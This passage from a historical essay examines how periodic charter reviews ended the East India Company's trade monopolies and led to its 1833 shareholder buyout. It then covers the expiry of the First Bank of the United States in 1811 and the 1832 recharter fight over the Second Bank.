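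The war with France made the manufacturers' case more urgent. From 1806 Napoleon tried to shut British goods out of Europe, and trade with the United States also suffered in the years before Britain and the United States went to war in June 1812. Glasgow's petition of March 1812 presented trade with Asia as a way to make up for the "partial and temporary loss of European commerce" (Hansard's text). Glasgow's merchants also worried about unrest among unemployed workers.

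Distress explains the number of petitions better than it explains the act. Kirkman Finlay testified that trade in Glasgow had been at its worst around the middle of 1811 and had slowly improved since. The India trade was not due to open until 1814, so the act could not help a weaver who was out of work in 1812. Parliament was also making a lasting change, although the petitioners themselves called their loss temporary.

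### The murder of Spencer Perceval

Bogart argues that chance also played a part. In May 1812 an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval. Lord Liverpool replaced him in June and held an election in October. The share of the Company's members in the Commons who supported the government fell from 57 percent in April 1812 to 28 percent in the new Parliament. Bogart suggests that this left the Company too weak to defend itself in the debates of 1813, and he quotes a director who admitted he "had no idea we stood on such weak ground".

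Perceval's murder cannot explain why ministers decided to open the India trade. Robert Dundas had made this a condition of renewing the charter in December 1808, and as Lord Melville he repeated it for Perceval's government in December 1811. The directors gave way two months before Perceval died. More than half of their members supported the government at the time, but this did not save the monopoly.

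The change looks less like a defeat in numbers of members than in percentages. In April 1812, about 51 of the Company's 89 members supported the government, 34 opposed it and about four did neither. In June 1813, about 24 of its 87 members supported the government, 27 opposed it and 36 did neither. The opposition had also lost members, and most of the change came either from members who stopped taking a side or from a difference in how the lists classified people.

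The second list is also a problem because it dates from June 1813, when the Commons was debating the charter. Some of the Company's members may have stopped supporting the government because of the bill, in which case the dispute over the monopoly caused the fall in support rather than the reverse. By August 1818, with Liverpool still prime minister, 66 percent of the Company's members supported the government, which suggests a temporary dispute more than a lasting loss of connections.

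The share price is even weaker evidence. Bogart calculates that the Company's shares fell by 6.4 percent relative to the Bank of England's between the end of May 1812 and the end of March 1813. Investors who thought that Perceval's death had hurt the Company would have sold within days, before this period begins. Those ten months also include the outbreak of war with America, an election and the outports' campaign. The relative fall could also mean that the Bank's shares did well.

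Perceval's death might have affected the questions still undecided after March 1812, above all whether private ships had to return to London. A government that depended on the Company's members might have required this as a concession to them. But Bogart does not show that Perceval was inclined to do so, and we cannot tell from his evidence what would have happened if Perceval had lived.

### Webster's account and Bogart's

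Webster and Bogart agree on many of the facts, and Bogart relies on Webster for some of them, including the government's fear of riots when prices rose in 1812. They disagree about who drove events. In Bogart's account, a growing manufacturing interest pressed for change, and the Company, weakened and of less fiscal value, could not resist. According to CAPASIA's summary, Webster gives the leading part to the government, which wanted to strengthen the home economy during the war with Napoleon. Kumagai reports that Webster ranks the government's own concerns about inflation and supplies of raw materials above pressure from the provincial lobby.

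The letters of 1808 and 1809 support Webster on the original decision. Dundas set his condition more than three years before Birmingham wrote to Glasgow. The directors also guessed at a wartime motive, writing in January 1809 that ministers might naturally want new outlets for trade "at such a crisis". But Dundas was not acting in isolation from the provinces, since he mentioned what the public would probably expect, and Liverpool and Manchester had made their expectations clear in 1792.

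Kumagai objects that Webster underrates the lobbyists, and that the historians Cain and Hopkins do too when they describe the act as essentially a wartime measure. His objection is strongest on the ports. In March 1812 the Company was still asking to keep the trade in London, and its allies among the London merchants wanted the same, but the outports defeated them. Kumagai infers the lobby's influence mainly from its organisation, its contacts and the result, which does not prove that it changed ministers' minds. Lobbying is still the most likely explanation for the opening of the outports, because neither inflation nor the need for raw cotton required ships to unload in Liverpool or Glasgow.

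The outports opposed the Company's China monopoly with the same organisation and arguments they used against its India monopoly, but on China they failed. Bogart's revenue figures explain that failure better than anything in Webster's account.

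## The East India Company, 1833 to 1874: loss of the China trade and the buying out of its shareholders

In 1813 merchants in the outports gained the right to trade with India, but the Company kept its China monopoly because ministers would not risk the tax revenue from tea. Tea still brought in between £3 million and £4 million a year in tax in 1833, yet Parliament opened the China trade that summer with little resistance. The Company stopped trading altogether. Its shareholders received a fixed dividend charged on the revenues of India, and the Company continued to govern the country until 1858.

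### Tea without a monopoly

In June 1833 Sir George Staunton, whom ministers acknowledged as an authority on China, repeated the old fiscal argument that no other tax as large as the tea duty came in so reliably or weighed so lightly on the public. Charles Grant, president of the Board of Control, replied with a new way to collect it, from private importers rather than through a single company. Customs officials and tea traders had suggested sorting tea into four or five classes with a fixed duty on each. The United States had done this before it abolished its tea duty, and according to Grant's speech in Hansard, every witness asked about it agreed that American revenue had not suffered. The tea already in the Company's warehouses would also last the country for two years after the monopoly ended.

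Grant drew on several years of parliamentary inquiry. The witnesses listed in *China Trade*, a volume of evidence from 1831, include a London tea broker, a Manchester cotton manufacturer and Charles Everett, an American agent who bought goods in England for the China market. Everett's business weakened the case for the monopoly, because a British manufacturer could sell to China through an American, while a Liverpool merchant who shipped the same goods there himself would have been trading illegally.

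The inquiries also let critics measure what the monopoly cost tea drinkers by comparing the Company's prices with those in countries where the trade was open. In his thesis, Kumagai compares English and Dutch tea prices for 1772, when both countries had a monopoly company, and 1827, when the Dutch company had been gone for almost thirty years. If English tea had become more expensive relative to Dutch tea, the monopoly would be a likely cause, though the two countries might also have bought different grades or paid different freight. A percentage duty would make any overcharge worse. At 100 percent, for example, a shilling added by the seller costs the buyer two. Grant wanted fixed duties partly because percentage duties raised the price too much.

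The monopoly was already much less complete. It covered trade between Britain and China, but private British merchants carried goods between India and China. Grant put the Company's China trade at 13.5 million in 1813–14 and 11.6 million in 1829–30, while private trade at Canton grew from 9 million to 31 million. Hansard prints these sums in pounds, but they are almost certainly dollars, because Staunton, in Hansard's *China Trade*, put the private trade at 25 million dollars a year. Part of the growth came from smuggling. Grant described a floating colony of five or six ships whose owners paid Chinese guard-ship commanders to leave them alone, and he admitted that China could not keep out opium.

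The Company's profits from China were falling too. Over the previous fifteen years, Grant gave them as £1.3 million for the first five years, £830,000 for the next five and £565,000 for the last five. These are probably annual averages, since the Company paid £630,000 a year in dividends. If so, profits from the trade no longer covered the dividend in the last five years. The low profits help to explain why the shareholders were willing to leave the trade, though they are an odd reason to open it to others.

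Staunton's stronger objection concerned the protection of British traders. They could trade at Canton only under the control of local officials, and he thought that only the Company's large purchases restrained those officials. He wanted a treaty with China before Parliament removed that influence. Grant expected an embassy to arouse suspicion and proposed royal commissioners with wide powers instead. He also quoted a petition of January 1831 in which the Hong merchants, the Chinese group licensed to deal with foreigners, asked who would be responsible for the British if the Company dissolved. The viceroy told them that Britain should appoint a chief. His answer showed that the Chinese authorities expected a change, but not that they would accept an official sent by the king.

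The House rejected Staunton's resolutions without a division. Two employees stayed to close the Company's Canton factory and left only in 1839, when, CAPASIA notes, the First Opium War was beginning. The war gives some support to Staunton's warning, but the opium smuggling that led to the war had developed while the Company still had its monopoly.

### New allies and a new Parliament

London's private merchants had sided with the Company against the provincial campaign of 1812 and 1813. Kumagai finds that some of them worked with the provinces in the campaign of 1829 to 1833, because the opening of India had made them business partners. They were connected through agency houses, firms that traded in Asia and invested the savings of Britons who worked there. Kumagai traces such connections at James Finlay & Co. of Glasgow and argues that they became a source of political influence. By this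 time Liverpool had its own East India association, and Manchester lobbied through its chamber of commerce.

The agency houses also had influence inside the Company. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, describes how they helped candidates win election as directors in the 1820s, and quotes a contemporary who said one house had put most of the directors on the board. That may be an exaggeration, but some of the directors who had to defend the monopoly owed their seats to private traders.

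In February 1830 a peer presented petitions from Manchester and Hull against renewing the Company's charter. Hull's petitioners wanted the government to give the Company the legally required notice, and the peer assumed, according to Hansard, that it had already done so. In fact, a minister did not move the resolution until 15 April 1831, a week before the deadline for giving three years' notice to end the charter in April 1834. The state would repay the £1,207,559 it still owed the Company, and Hansard records the minister saying that he wanted to leave the question of renewal open. The old debt, about £4.2 million in Lord North's day, now gave the Company very little protection.

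Historians often connect the end of the monopoly with the Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats in the Commons to Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Sheffield. The inquiries and the notice both came before the act, which limits how much it can explain. It probably mattered more by removing any hope that the Company could win a vote. Grant said that the nation had made up its mind about the China trade over the twenty years since the last renewal. Few members came to hear him. Thomas Babington Macaulay, who also spoke for the government on India, complained the next month that an ordinary turnpike bill usually drew more members.

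The Company still had some defenders. Hansard records that Poplar, a parish in London's docklands, petitioned against taking away the Company's trade. It also records that Sir Robert Inglis said, at the last Commons stage of the bill to open the China trade, that the Company should at least have been free to trade alongside private merchants.

### The terms of the buyout

The government proposed to let the Company's privilege lapse and to buy its business. The Company would hand its commercial and territorial property to the Crown on behalf of India's government, and would suspend its right to trade. In return, it would govern India for another twenty years, and its shareholders would receive 10.5 percent a year on their stock. According to Philips, they had received the same dividend since 1793.

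The shareholders debated the plan over seven days in April 1833. The Gazette printed the resolution they were to vote on, which accepted the plan on several conditions. The guarantee fund behind the dividend had to be large enough to redeem the stock after forty years. If Parliament took India away from the Company after the twenty-year term, shareholders had to be free to demand their capital at once and resume trading with it. The Company also wanted a way to inform Parliament when the Board of Control overruled the directors. The resolution passed by a large majority.

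Ministers agreed to the option to demand repayment, refused the provision for publicity, and put £2 million into the guarantee fund. The directors asked for £3 million. The fund was supposed to grow to £12 million in forty years, which required about 4.6 percent interest starting from £2 million but only 3.5 percent from £3 million. The directors gave way, though their chairman and his deputy dissented.

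In the documents, the redemption price is £100 for every £5 5s. of annuity. A holder of £100 of stock received twice that annuity, £10 10s. a year, so redeeming the stock would cost £200. The annual bill of £630,000 implies £6 million of stock, which would cost £12 million to redeem. Hansard reports Grant as proposing a guarantee fund of £12 million. He must have meant the amount the fund would eventually reach, since ministers started it with only £2 million.

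Over forty years, a holder of £100 of stock would collect

40 × £10.50 + £200 = £620

Most of that money was a long way off in 1833. At an interest rate i, and treating the dividend as one payment a year, it was worth

10.5 × [1 − (1 + i)^−40] / i + 200 / (1 + i)^40

| Interest rate | Value of dividends | Value of redemption payment | Total per £100 of stock | All £6 million of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
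| 3.5 percent | £224 | £51 | £275 | £16.5 million |
| 4 percent | £208 | £42 | £249 | £15.0 million |
| 5 percent | £180 | £28 | £209 | £12.5 million |

The terms look generous compared with the stock's nominal value, but much less so compared with what the Company gave up. It valued its commercial assets at £19 million, more than the annuity was worth at any of these rates. Invested at 3.3 percent, £19 million would have paid the same £630,000 a year and left the capital intact. In an amendment, later withdrawn, one shareholder complained that ministers would not let the Company do this.

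Grant did not accept the £19 million as settled. He said the accounts were so complicated that examining them would lead to a long and unsatisfactory argument, and he called the terms a compromise. The Company had run a business and a government side by side for nearly seventy years, so nobody could easily say which debts belonged to which. The annuity removed the danger to shareholders that India's creditors or the state would claim part of the property. Whether they sold too cheaply depends on how much of the £19 million they would have kept after such a dispute.

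### Who bore the cost?

Sir Robert Peel interrupted Grant to ask whether Britain would be liable for the payment. Grant answered that the annuity was "totally independent of the finances of this country" and would come entirely from the territorial revenue of India. Indian taxpayers would therefore pay £630,000 a year to shareholders, most of whom lived in Britain. Philips counts 2,140 shareholders in 1831 and cites a finding that 46 of the 49 largest shareholders in 1799 lived in or near London.

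In exchange for paying the annuity, India received the Company's commercial property. If the property really sold for £19 million, India's government could have put £2 million into the guarantee fund and used the other £17 million to repay debt. At 5 percent interest, that would have saved £850,000 a year, more than the £630,000 annuity. To break even, the government would have needed £14.6 million from the sale, leaving £12.6 million to repay debt. Grant called any loss to India trifling, which was reasonable if the Company's valuation was roughly right.

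India bore the risk that the valuation was wrong, because the shareholders' income was fixed and the British Treasury owed nothing. Any shortfall had to come from Indian taxpayers, who had no vote on the terms. Grant expected India to have a surplus of about £150,000 in the first year, on revenues that had been about £22 million in 1828–29. One bad harvest or a small war could eliminate that surplus.

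Grant also expected the separation of trade and government to improve how India was governed. He said that because the Company had paid its dividends out of commerce, the directors had not watched spending in India closely enough. Charging the dividend on Indian revenue gave them a reason to care whether India was solvent, but a weak one, since a fixed dividend did not rise when they saved money.

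### 1853 to 1874

In 1853, as the Company's twenty-year term was running out, Parliament passed an act that set no new term and left India under the Company until Parliament decided otherwise. UK Parliament nevertheless lists the act with earlier twenty-year extensions. The act also reduced the number of directors from 24 to 18, six of whom the Crown would eventually appoint.

A fixed term had been useful when the Company had loans to offer or a trade to protect. By 1853 it had neither, and its dividend was safe whether or not it governed India. Parliament would have gained nothing by restricting itself for another twenty years.

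The terms of 1833 gave Parliament one reason to leave the Company in office. If the Company lost India, its shareholders could demand their £12 million immediately. At 4 percent interest, a fund that started with £2 million would have held about £4.4 million after twenty years, so India would have had to pay the remaining £7.6 million. There is no direct evidence here that this sum influenced ministers, and the simpler explanation is that most of them still preferred to govern India through the Company.

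In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. The Company's troops suppressed it brutally. Parliament responded with the Government of India Act of 1858, which transferred the Company's territories and armed forces to the Crown. A secretary of state, advised by a council, replaced the directors. The 1853 act had set no fixed term for the Company's rule, so Parliament could end it without cutting short a promised term.

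The Company survived as a corporation with shareholders but had almost nothing to do. Its dividend continued for another sixteen years, so the shareholders evidently did not use their right to be paid off in 1858. They had good reason to wait, because redemption would have given them £200, while sixteen more years of dividends followed by £200 were worth about £229 at 4 percent interest.

The forty years ended in April 1874. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* stopped the dividend on the 30th of that month, transferred the guarantee fund to the secretary of state and let him offer shareholders other securities in exchange for their claims. It also provided for the Company's dissolution, which followed in 1874. By then the Bank of England was keeping the Company's register of shareholders.

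### Did the reviews weaken the Company or preserve it?

According to UK Parliament's history, the acts of 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853 "successively whittled away" the Company's commercial rights. Private merchants gained a little cargo space, then the India trade and finally the China trade, each time as a charter term was running out. Without fixed expiry dates, the Company's opponents would have had to persuade a government to reopen the question, as Hull's petitioners knew when they asked for notice in 1830. Opening trade in stages also gave Parliament twenty years' experience of an open India trade before it opened the China trade in 1833, and the merchants who had profited from the India trade lobbied for the later change.

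The same acts kept the Company in power over India. Philips observes that it became the dominant power there during the decades in which it lost its trading privileges. It went on annexing territory after 1833, and by 1856 it ruled the subcontinent directly or through allied princes. According to The Victorian Web, James Silk Buckingham, the new MP for Sheffield, whom the Company had once expelled from India, called it "preposterous" to entrust India's government to a joint-stock company. Parliament nevertheless left the Company in charge, and the arrangement lasted another 24 years.

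Grant wanted the Company to stay because he thought that it protected India from British party politics and that any other government might prove no better, so the Company did not trick Parliament into the settlement. The shareholders' monopoly was about to end, and their alternative to the annuity was to keep the disputed assets and compete with private traders. The settlement secured their cooperation and spared ministers a long fight over the accounts, with India bearing most of the risk.

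Manufacturers and merchants in Britain wanted access to trade, and they could press for it during charter reviews by petitioning, paying for lobbyists and, after 1832, electing MPs for their own towns. The Company's Indian subjects had no comparable way to take part in a renewal, and few British voters cared who governed them. Periodic review therefore reduced the Company's privileges against other Britons much more than its power over Indians, which ended only after the 1857 rebellion.

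## The First Bank of the United States: a charter that expired in 1811

Congress gave the First Bank of the United States a charter that expired on a fixed date in 1811, so the bank's opponents only had to stop a new act from passing. Its shareholders were not given a guaranteed income, as the East India Company's were when that company lost its last monopoly in 1833.

### The charter of 1791

Alexander Hamilton, the first secretary of the Treasury, proposed the Bank in December 1790 and modeled it on the Bank of England. It had a capital of $10 million in 25,000 shares. Private investors subscribed $8 million and could pay three-quarters of it in federal debt, much as the Bank of England had accepted discounted tallies in 1697. The government bought the other $2 million in shares with money it borrowed from the Bank.

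The U.S. Congress made the subscribers a corporation until 4 March 1811 and pledged "the faith of the United States" that no federal law would establish another bank before then. It also required the government to accept the Bank's notes in all payments, including taxes. But the pledge bound only Congress, so the states could still charter other banks. The exclusive privilege was therefore much narrower than the Bank of England's after 1708.

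The House passed the bill to charter the bank by 39 votes to 20. According to the National Park Service's *Establishing the First Bank*, 33 of the 39 supporters came from the north, and almost all the opponents came from the south. The Constitution does not mention corporations, and James Madison, Thomas Jefferson and the attorney general, Edmund Randolph, told President Washington that Congress had no power to create one. Hamilton replied that the government had implied powers as well as those the Constitution listed, and Washington signed the bill.

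The federal government's shares in the Bank might have given later governments a reason to keep it, but the government held them only until 1802. *The First Bank of the United States* (Cowen 2008) describes how the directors, alarmed when the government's debt to the Bank passed $6 million in 1795, asked for partial repayment. The Treasury raised the money by selling its shares. In January 1811 the government owed the Bank $2.75 million and had $1.93 million on deposit there, so its net debt was about $820,000. Congress could let the charter end without first repaying this debt, whereas Parliament had to repay the Bank of England in full before ending its charter.

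### The Bank asks for renewal, 1808 to 1810

In March 1808, three years before the charter expired, the Bank's stockholders asked Congress for a new term, warning that without one they would have to start winding up the business. The Senate referred the petition to Albert Gallatin, the Treasury secretary. Gallatin belonged to Jefferson and Madison's Republican party, which had grown up in opposition to Hamilton's policies, but on 3 March 1809 he recommended renewal. He told the Senate that the Bank kept public money safe, moved it around the country and lent to the government when asked.

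Gallatin also worked out what the privilege was worth, as the National Monetary Commission's *The First and Second Banks of the United States* recounts. The Bank paid dividends of about 8.5 percent when the market rate of interest was 6 percent. The difference came to $250,000 a year on its capital, or $125,000 every half-year. Over twenty years this was worth

$125,000 × [1 − 1.03^−40] / 0.03 ≈ $2.89 million

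This method attributes all profit above 6 percent to the charter, as Sir George Savile did with the Bank of England's profits in 1781. Gallatin thought the Bank would pay $1.25 million at most, and he cared more about other terms. He wanted the Bank to pay interest on large government deposits and to let the government borrow up to three-fifths of its capital. He also proposed tripling that capital to $30 million, with half of the new total reserved for the states, which would appoint some of the directors of their local branches.

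A House bill of April 1810 to renew the charter would have required the Bank to pay $1.25 million and to lend the government up to $5 million on three months' notice. Members debated it on 13 April and took it no further. The Bank then cut its lending, and other Philadelphia banks followed. This caused so much distress among merchants that the Bank's directors agreed with the state banks to keep lending "until the last hour". The stockholders' second petition, dated 10 December 1810, left Congress less than three months to act.

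### The votes of January and February 1811

On 24 January 1811 the House voted to postpone the renewal bill indefinitely, in effect rejecting it. Cowen gives the margin as 65 to 64. Two days earlier Virginia's legislature had instructed its senators to oppose renewal, but the resolution reached the House only on 26 January, too late to affect its vote.

Joseph North and 867 other Philadelphians then petitioned the Senate in *Bank of the United States* (1811). They wrote that credit was "almost suspended" and asked for a renewal or, failing that, enough time for the Bank to close gradually, but Congress granted neither.

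The Senate considered a separate bill from William Crawford of Georgia. On 20 February it split 17 to 17 on a motion to kill the bill, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie in favour of the motion. The U.S. Senate's *Vice President Tie Votes 1789 Present* lists a casting vote by him on that date. Hatfield (1997), in *George Clinton (1805-1812)*, quotes his explanation that "Government is not to be strengthened by an assumption of doubtful powers". Clinton argued that the Constitution gave Congress no express power to create corporations, and that if the government needed that power, the Constitution should be amended. Henry Clay, who opposed the Bank as a senator at the time but later became a leading defender of its successor, claimed that Clinton had dictated the speech to him.

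Clinton also had personal reasons to embarrass the administration. He had sought the presidency in 1808, when Madison was the party's candidate, and he opposed Madison's policies throughout his second term as vice president. His stated reason is still credible, since he had been a prominent opponent of the Constitution in 1788 on the grounds that it gave the federal government too much power.

Hatfield points out that Clinton's vote did not defeat the Bank by itself, because the House had already rejected renewal. The ABA Banking Journal reports that people did not think the House vote was fatal. A Senate bill would have gone to the House for another vote and could have passed if one member had changed sides, so Clinton's vote probably ended a real chance of renewal.

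### How the expiry rule affected the outcome

If Clinton had not voted, the tie would have defeated the motion and kept Crawford's bill alive. But the same 17 senators could not have passed the bill, because a tie on final passage would have defeated it too.

The First Bank would probably have survived if Congress had copied the British rule, under which the Bank of England stayed in business unless Parliament closed it. Opponents had a majority of one in each chamber, counting Clinton's vote in the Senate, so they might just have passed a bill to close the American bank. But Madison, who accepted the bank by 1811, could have vetoed the bill, and opponents were far short of the two-thirds needed to override him. This assumes that members would have voted the same way on closing a working bank as on declining to renew its charter, and some might have found closure harder to support.

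Because the charter would expire unless Congress renewed it, opponents could also end the Bank by delaying a decision, even without a majority. Congress reached no decision in 1808 or 1810, and each time the Bank's customers had more reason to worry as the deadline approached.

In return for renewal, the Bank's agents offered a House committee a loan, a sum of money or new shares for the government. But raising the offer could not win over members who thought Congress had no right to sell the privilege. Gallatin was also in a weaker position than Lord North or William Pitt, who could usually count on a majority in the Commons for their bargains with the Bank of England.

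The Treasury did not urgently need money either. Gallatin had managed for years without asking the Bank for help. Most of the Bank of England's renewals provided needed money to a government at war, whereas the United States was still at peace in early 1811.

### Why half of Congress opposed the Bank

Poor management does not explain why the charter expired. Economic historians generally regard the Bank as a success, according to the University of Groningen's *The First Bank of the United States (1791-1811)*. The Bank held $5.0 million in gold and silver, according to the accounts in the Treasury Department's *Bank of the United States*, which Gallatin signed the day before the House vote. That was enough to cover almost all its notes in circulation, or 37 percent of all its debts payable on demand.

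Many members of Congress sincerely objected to the Bank on constitutional grounds, but that objection had failed by a wide margin in 1791. Madison, once its most important supporter, now thought that twenty years of practice had settled the matter. Jefferson had signed an act in 1804 that let the Bank open a branch in New Orleans, and the Bank's supporters took this as proof that he had dropped his objection.

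Two other votes show that the House had no general objection to banks. On 31 January 1811, a week after it rejected the Bank, it voted 90 to 23 to continue the charter of the Bank of Alexandria, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. On 11 February it voted 70 to 35 to create a second bank there (Voteview, *11th Congress > House > Vote 226*). Alexandria was then part of the District of Columbia, where the Constitution gives Congress full power to legislate. A member could therefore support both local banks and still believe a national one was unconstitutional.

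Opponents claimed that foreign shareholders influenced the Bank. Gallatin reported that foreigners owned nearly three-quarters of the stock. The printed report gives their holding as 1,800 shares, but the figure must be 18,000, since he valued the holding at $7.2 million and each share had a face value of $400. Cowen calls the charge false because foreigners could not elect directors. The charter was slightly less strict, since it required directors to be citizens but barred shareholders living abroad only from voting by proxy. Few European investors would have crossed the Atlantic to vote in person.

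Closing the Bank was also an odd way to deal with foreign ownership. Gallatin pointed out that the country would have to send the whole $7.2 million abroad at once, while renewal would cost only the dividends, about $612,000 a year. He offered to replace the foreigners with American subscribers. Anyone who objected only to foreign ownership should have preferred that to closure, so it probably wasn't the main reason opponents voted to end the Bank, even though it was a useful argument for them.

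Cowen blames politics, and party did matter. The Federalists, Hamilton's old party, supported renewal. The Republicans had a large majority in both chambers, so the votes were close only because many of them sided with the Bank. Republicans were also divided over Gallatin. In 1809, Clinton's supporters had joined Senator William Branch Giles of Virginia and others to stop Madison from making Gallatin secretary of state, and Giles was now a leading opponent of the Bank.

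State banks had the most to gain from the charter's expiry. *Hayward's United States Gazetteer* (1853) counts 23 founded before 1800 and a total of 89 banks in the country by 1810. The ABA Banking Journal says the state banks lobbied against renewal because the national bank could discipline them by refusing their notes. The Bank of Pennsylvania had come under similar pressure in 1802, when its debt to the national bank grew by $100,000 a week and its cashier went to Washington for help.

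State banks had only a modest amount to gain from the federal deposits. They already held $875,000 of them, or 31 percent, and the $1.93 million in the national bank was less than 4 percent of the capital of all the country's banks. The national bank's private business was worth much more. Customers owed it $14.6 million on loans, and its $5 million of notes would leave circulation and make room for its competitors' notes.

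Some state banks had a reason to want the Bank to survive, because it held about $1.3 million in their notes and unpaid balances and would have to collect that money if it closed. In its petition, the Bank presented this kind of credit as a service to the state banks.

In 1803 Jefferson told Gallatin that he wanted to make "all the banks Republican" by sharing federal deposits among them according to their political loyalty. This plan would have combined the state banks' interests with those of his party, which makes it difficult to separate party from business as a cause. Trying to separate them would require analysing members' votes individually, which Cowen does not do.

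The growth of the state banks best explains what had changed since 1791, because the constitutional argument against the Bank dated from its founding and Republican leaders no longer pressed it. But there is little direct evidence that the lobbying changed votes. With margins of one vote, a personal quarrel or a legislature's instructions could also have decided the result.

### Closure, war and the return of a national bank

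The Bank closed on 3 March 1811. Congress had set an end date for the corporation without saying how it should collect what it was owed afterwards, and in January Gallatin could only presume that the government or the Bank would find a way. He estimated that if borrowers paid in full, the Bank would have its $10 million of capital and another $510,000 left after paying its creditors, or about $420 for each $400 share.

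Financial History (2018) reports that the number of state banks rose by 22 percent in the following year and reached 232 by 1816, almost double the 1811 number. It attributes this growth to the gap the Bank left. But Hayward's figures imply that the number of state banks was already growing by about 14 percent a year in the decade before 1810, while the Bank was open, and doubling in five years takes about 15 percent a year. The two sources may count banks differently, but they give little sign of a lasting acceleration. The Bank's closure may have had more effect on how many notes each bank issued, because nobody now collected notes across the country and presented them for payment.

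The United States went to war with Britain in June 1812. After British troops captured Washington in 1814, many banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver. By the end of the war the Treasury's finances were in disorder, and most of the country's money was state bank notes that holders could not convert.

The War of 1812 would have strained federal finances even with a national bank, though the bank's supporters blamed its absence for the strain. The federal debt grew by roughly $80 million between 1812 and 1816, and the $18 million that Gallatin had hoped to be able to borrow from an enlarged bank would have covered less than a quarter of that. A national bank might also have stopped paying out gold, as the Bank of England did during a war in 1797.

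The expiry probably did more harm to the currency. After 1797 the British had one bank's notes as everyday money, while Americans in 1814 had those of a great many banks. The government had also lost the only institution that could move its money quickly between regions. Gallatin had told the Senate that the state banks could not match this service.

Congress took two years and seven attempts to agree on a replacement. In April 1816 it chartered the Second Bank of the United States, and Madison signed the act. The government now had a war debt and a disordered currency to deal with, though the Constitution had not changed since 1811.

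## The Second Bank of the United States: Jackson's veto of the 1832 recharter

In 1832, both houses of Congress passed a bill to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the Bank lost its charter. The bill had passed by wider margins than those that defeated the First Bank's renewal in 1811. The Bank had applied for renewal four years before its charter expired, during an election campaign. Historians still disagree about why it applied then and why Jackson vetoed the bill.

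### What Congress granted in 1816

The government opened the negotiation over the Bank's charter, and was discussing the price before the Bank had any shareholders to bargain with. Late in 1815 a House committee concluded that a national bank was the surest way to bring gold and silver back into circulation. According to the Treasury Department's *National Bank*, the committee then asked for advice on several points, including "the bonus to be required for the charter".

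The *Act to incorporate the subscribers to the Bank of the United States* chartered the bank until 3 March 1836. The government took one-fifth of the $35 million capital and could pay for it with 5 percent bonds. Private subscribers supplied the other $28 million. They had to pay part of it in coin but could pay most of it in either coin or federal debt. The president appointed five of the 25 directors. Shareholders elected the other 20, but only American citizens could vote, a stricter rule than the First Bank's.

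In return for its "exclusive privileges and benefits", the Bank had to pay the government $1.5 million in three equal instalments, two, three and four years after it opened. Discounted at 6 percent, these were worth about $1.26 million when the Bank opened, or about $110,000 a year over the charter's term. The Bank also had to move public money around the country without charge. If it refused to redeem a note in coin, it owed the holder 12 percent interest.

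Congress pledged to create no other bank outside the District of Columbia while the charter lasted. As in 1791, the pledge did not bind the states, and 329 other banks were operating in the country by 1829. The Bank's exclusive privilege covered the federal government's business and the right to open branches in every state.

Another clause let the secretary of the Treasury move the government's deposits elsewhere, provided he gave Congress his reasons. Jackson later used this clause to cripple the Bank. Unlike the First Bank, the Second Bank had two years after its charter expired to collect its debts and sell its property.

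### How the Bank restrained other banks

The Bank had no legal authority over state-chartered banks, but it could still limit their lending. Hammond (1947), in *Jackson, Biddle, and the Bank of the United States*, explains how. Most federal revenue came from importers, who paid customs duties in state bank notes. Customs collectors deposited these notes at the Bank, which presented them to the issuing banks and demanded gold or silver. A state bank that had issued too many notes soon ran short of coin and had to lend less. The Bank's power to do this depended on the government's deposits, which supplied the notes.

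The Bank also made it cheaper to send money across the country. Daniel Webster told the Senate in May 1832 (*Speeches and Forensic Arguments*) that moving funds between distant cities had often cost 3 to 5 percent before the Bank opened, and sometimes 6 percent between New Orleans and Baltimore. The Bank charged perhaps less than half of one percent on average. It had lent more than $30 million in the states along the Mississippi and its tributaries, where settlers needed far more capital than they had. About a third of that sum was advances on bills that fell due when merchants elsewhere paid for western goods.

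Webster had argued the Bank's case before the Supreme Court, so he was not neutral. But Albert Gallatin, a former Treasury secretary who ran a state-chartered bank in New York during the 1830s, also wrote in 1831 that the Bank had "effectually checked excessive issues" by state banks.

The Bank's first president, William Jones, lent so recklessly that he nearly bankrupted it within three years. His successor, Langdon Cheves, saved it with harsh cuts that made it unpopular. Nicholas Biddle, who took over in 1823, ran the Bank well but spoke carelessly about it. When a Senate committee asked whether it ever oppressed state banks, he answered that it never had, although it could have destroyed nearly all of them. He meant to reassure the senators, but Jackson quoted the remark against him in the veto message.

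### Why *McCulloch v. Maryland* had not settled the matter

Maryland and Ohio had tried to tax the Bank's branches out of existence. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power to create the Bank and that a state could not tax it. The Court reaffirmed this ruling in 1824.

These rulings protected the existing charter, but they did not require Congress to pass another or a president to sign it. The Court also had less prestige than it later acquired. Hammond points out that when Gallatin wrote his defence of the Bank's constitutionality in 1831, he did not know the Court had ruled on the question.

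States' rights came up again in the debate of May 1832, when Senator Moore of Alabama proposed requiring the Bank to get a state's consent to keep a branch there and to pay state taxes on its loans. Webster replied that an unlimited power to tax was a power to expel. He also doubted that Congress could grant that power, because the Supreme Court had ruled that the Constitution barred state taxes on the Bank, and Congress could not amend the Constitution by statute.

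### The decision to apply four years early

In November 1829 Biddle first approached Jackson privately, offering to take over the last of the national debt so that Jackson could finish paying it off before his term ended. In return he asked for an early renewal. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *King Andrew and the Bank* says the offer struck Jackson as close to a bribe. In Britain under Lord North and William Pitt, such exchanges were the ordinary way to renew a charter. A few weeks later Jackson told Congress that many citizens doubted the Bank's constitutionality and that it had failed to provide a sound currency, although its notes were in fact accepted at face value throughout the country.

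Jackson repeated his opposition in 1830 and 1831, but in 1831 he appointed two supporters of the Bank, Edward Livingston as secretary of state and Louis McLane as Treasury secretary. They hoped to change his mind, and McLane wanted Biddle to wait until after the election of November 1832 to apply for a new charter. Senator Henry Clay, who was running for president against Jackson, urged Biddle to apply at once, and Webster supported an early application. The Bank's supporters introduced the recharter bill in January 1832.

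The choice was a gamble on how Jackson would act. If he won the election, he would stay in office until March 1837, a year after the charter expired, so the Bank could not wait for his successor to approve a renewal.

| What Jackson would do | Apply in January 1832 | Wait until after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Sign only while he needed votes | Renewal | Veto |
| Sign only after winning, with changes | Veto, and probably no second chance | Renewal |
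| Never sign, and win | Veto, with four years to wind up | Veto, with less time to wind up |
| Never sign, and lose | Renewal by his successor | Renewal by his successor |

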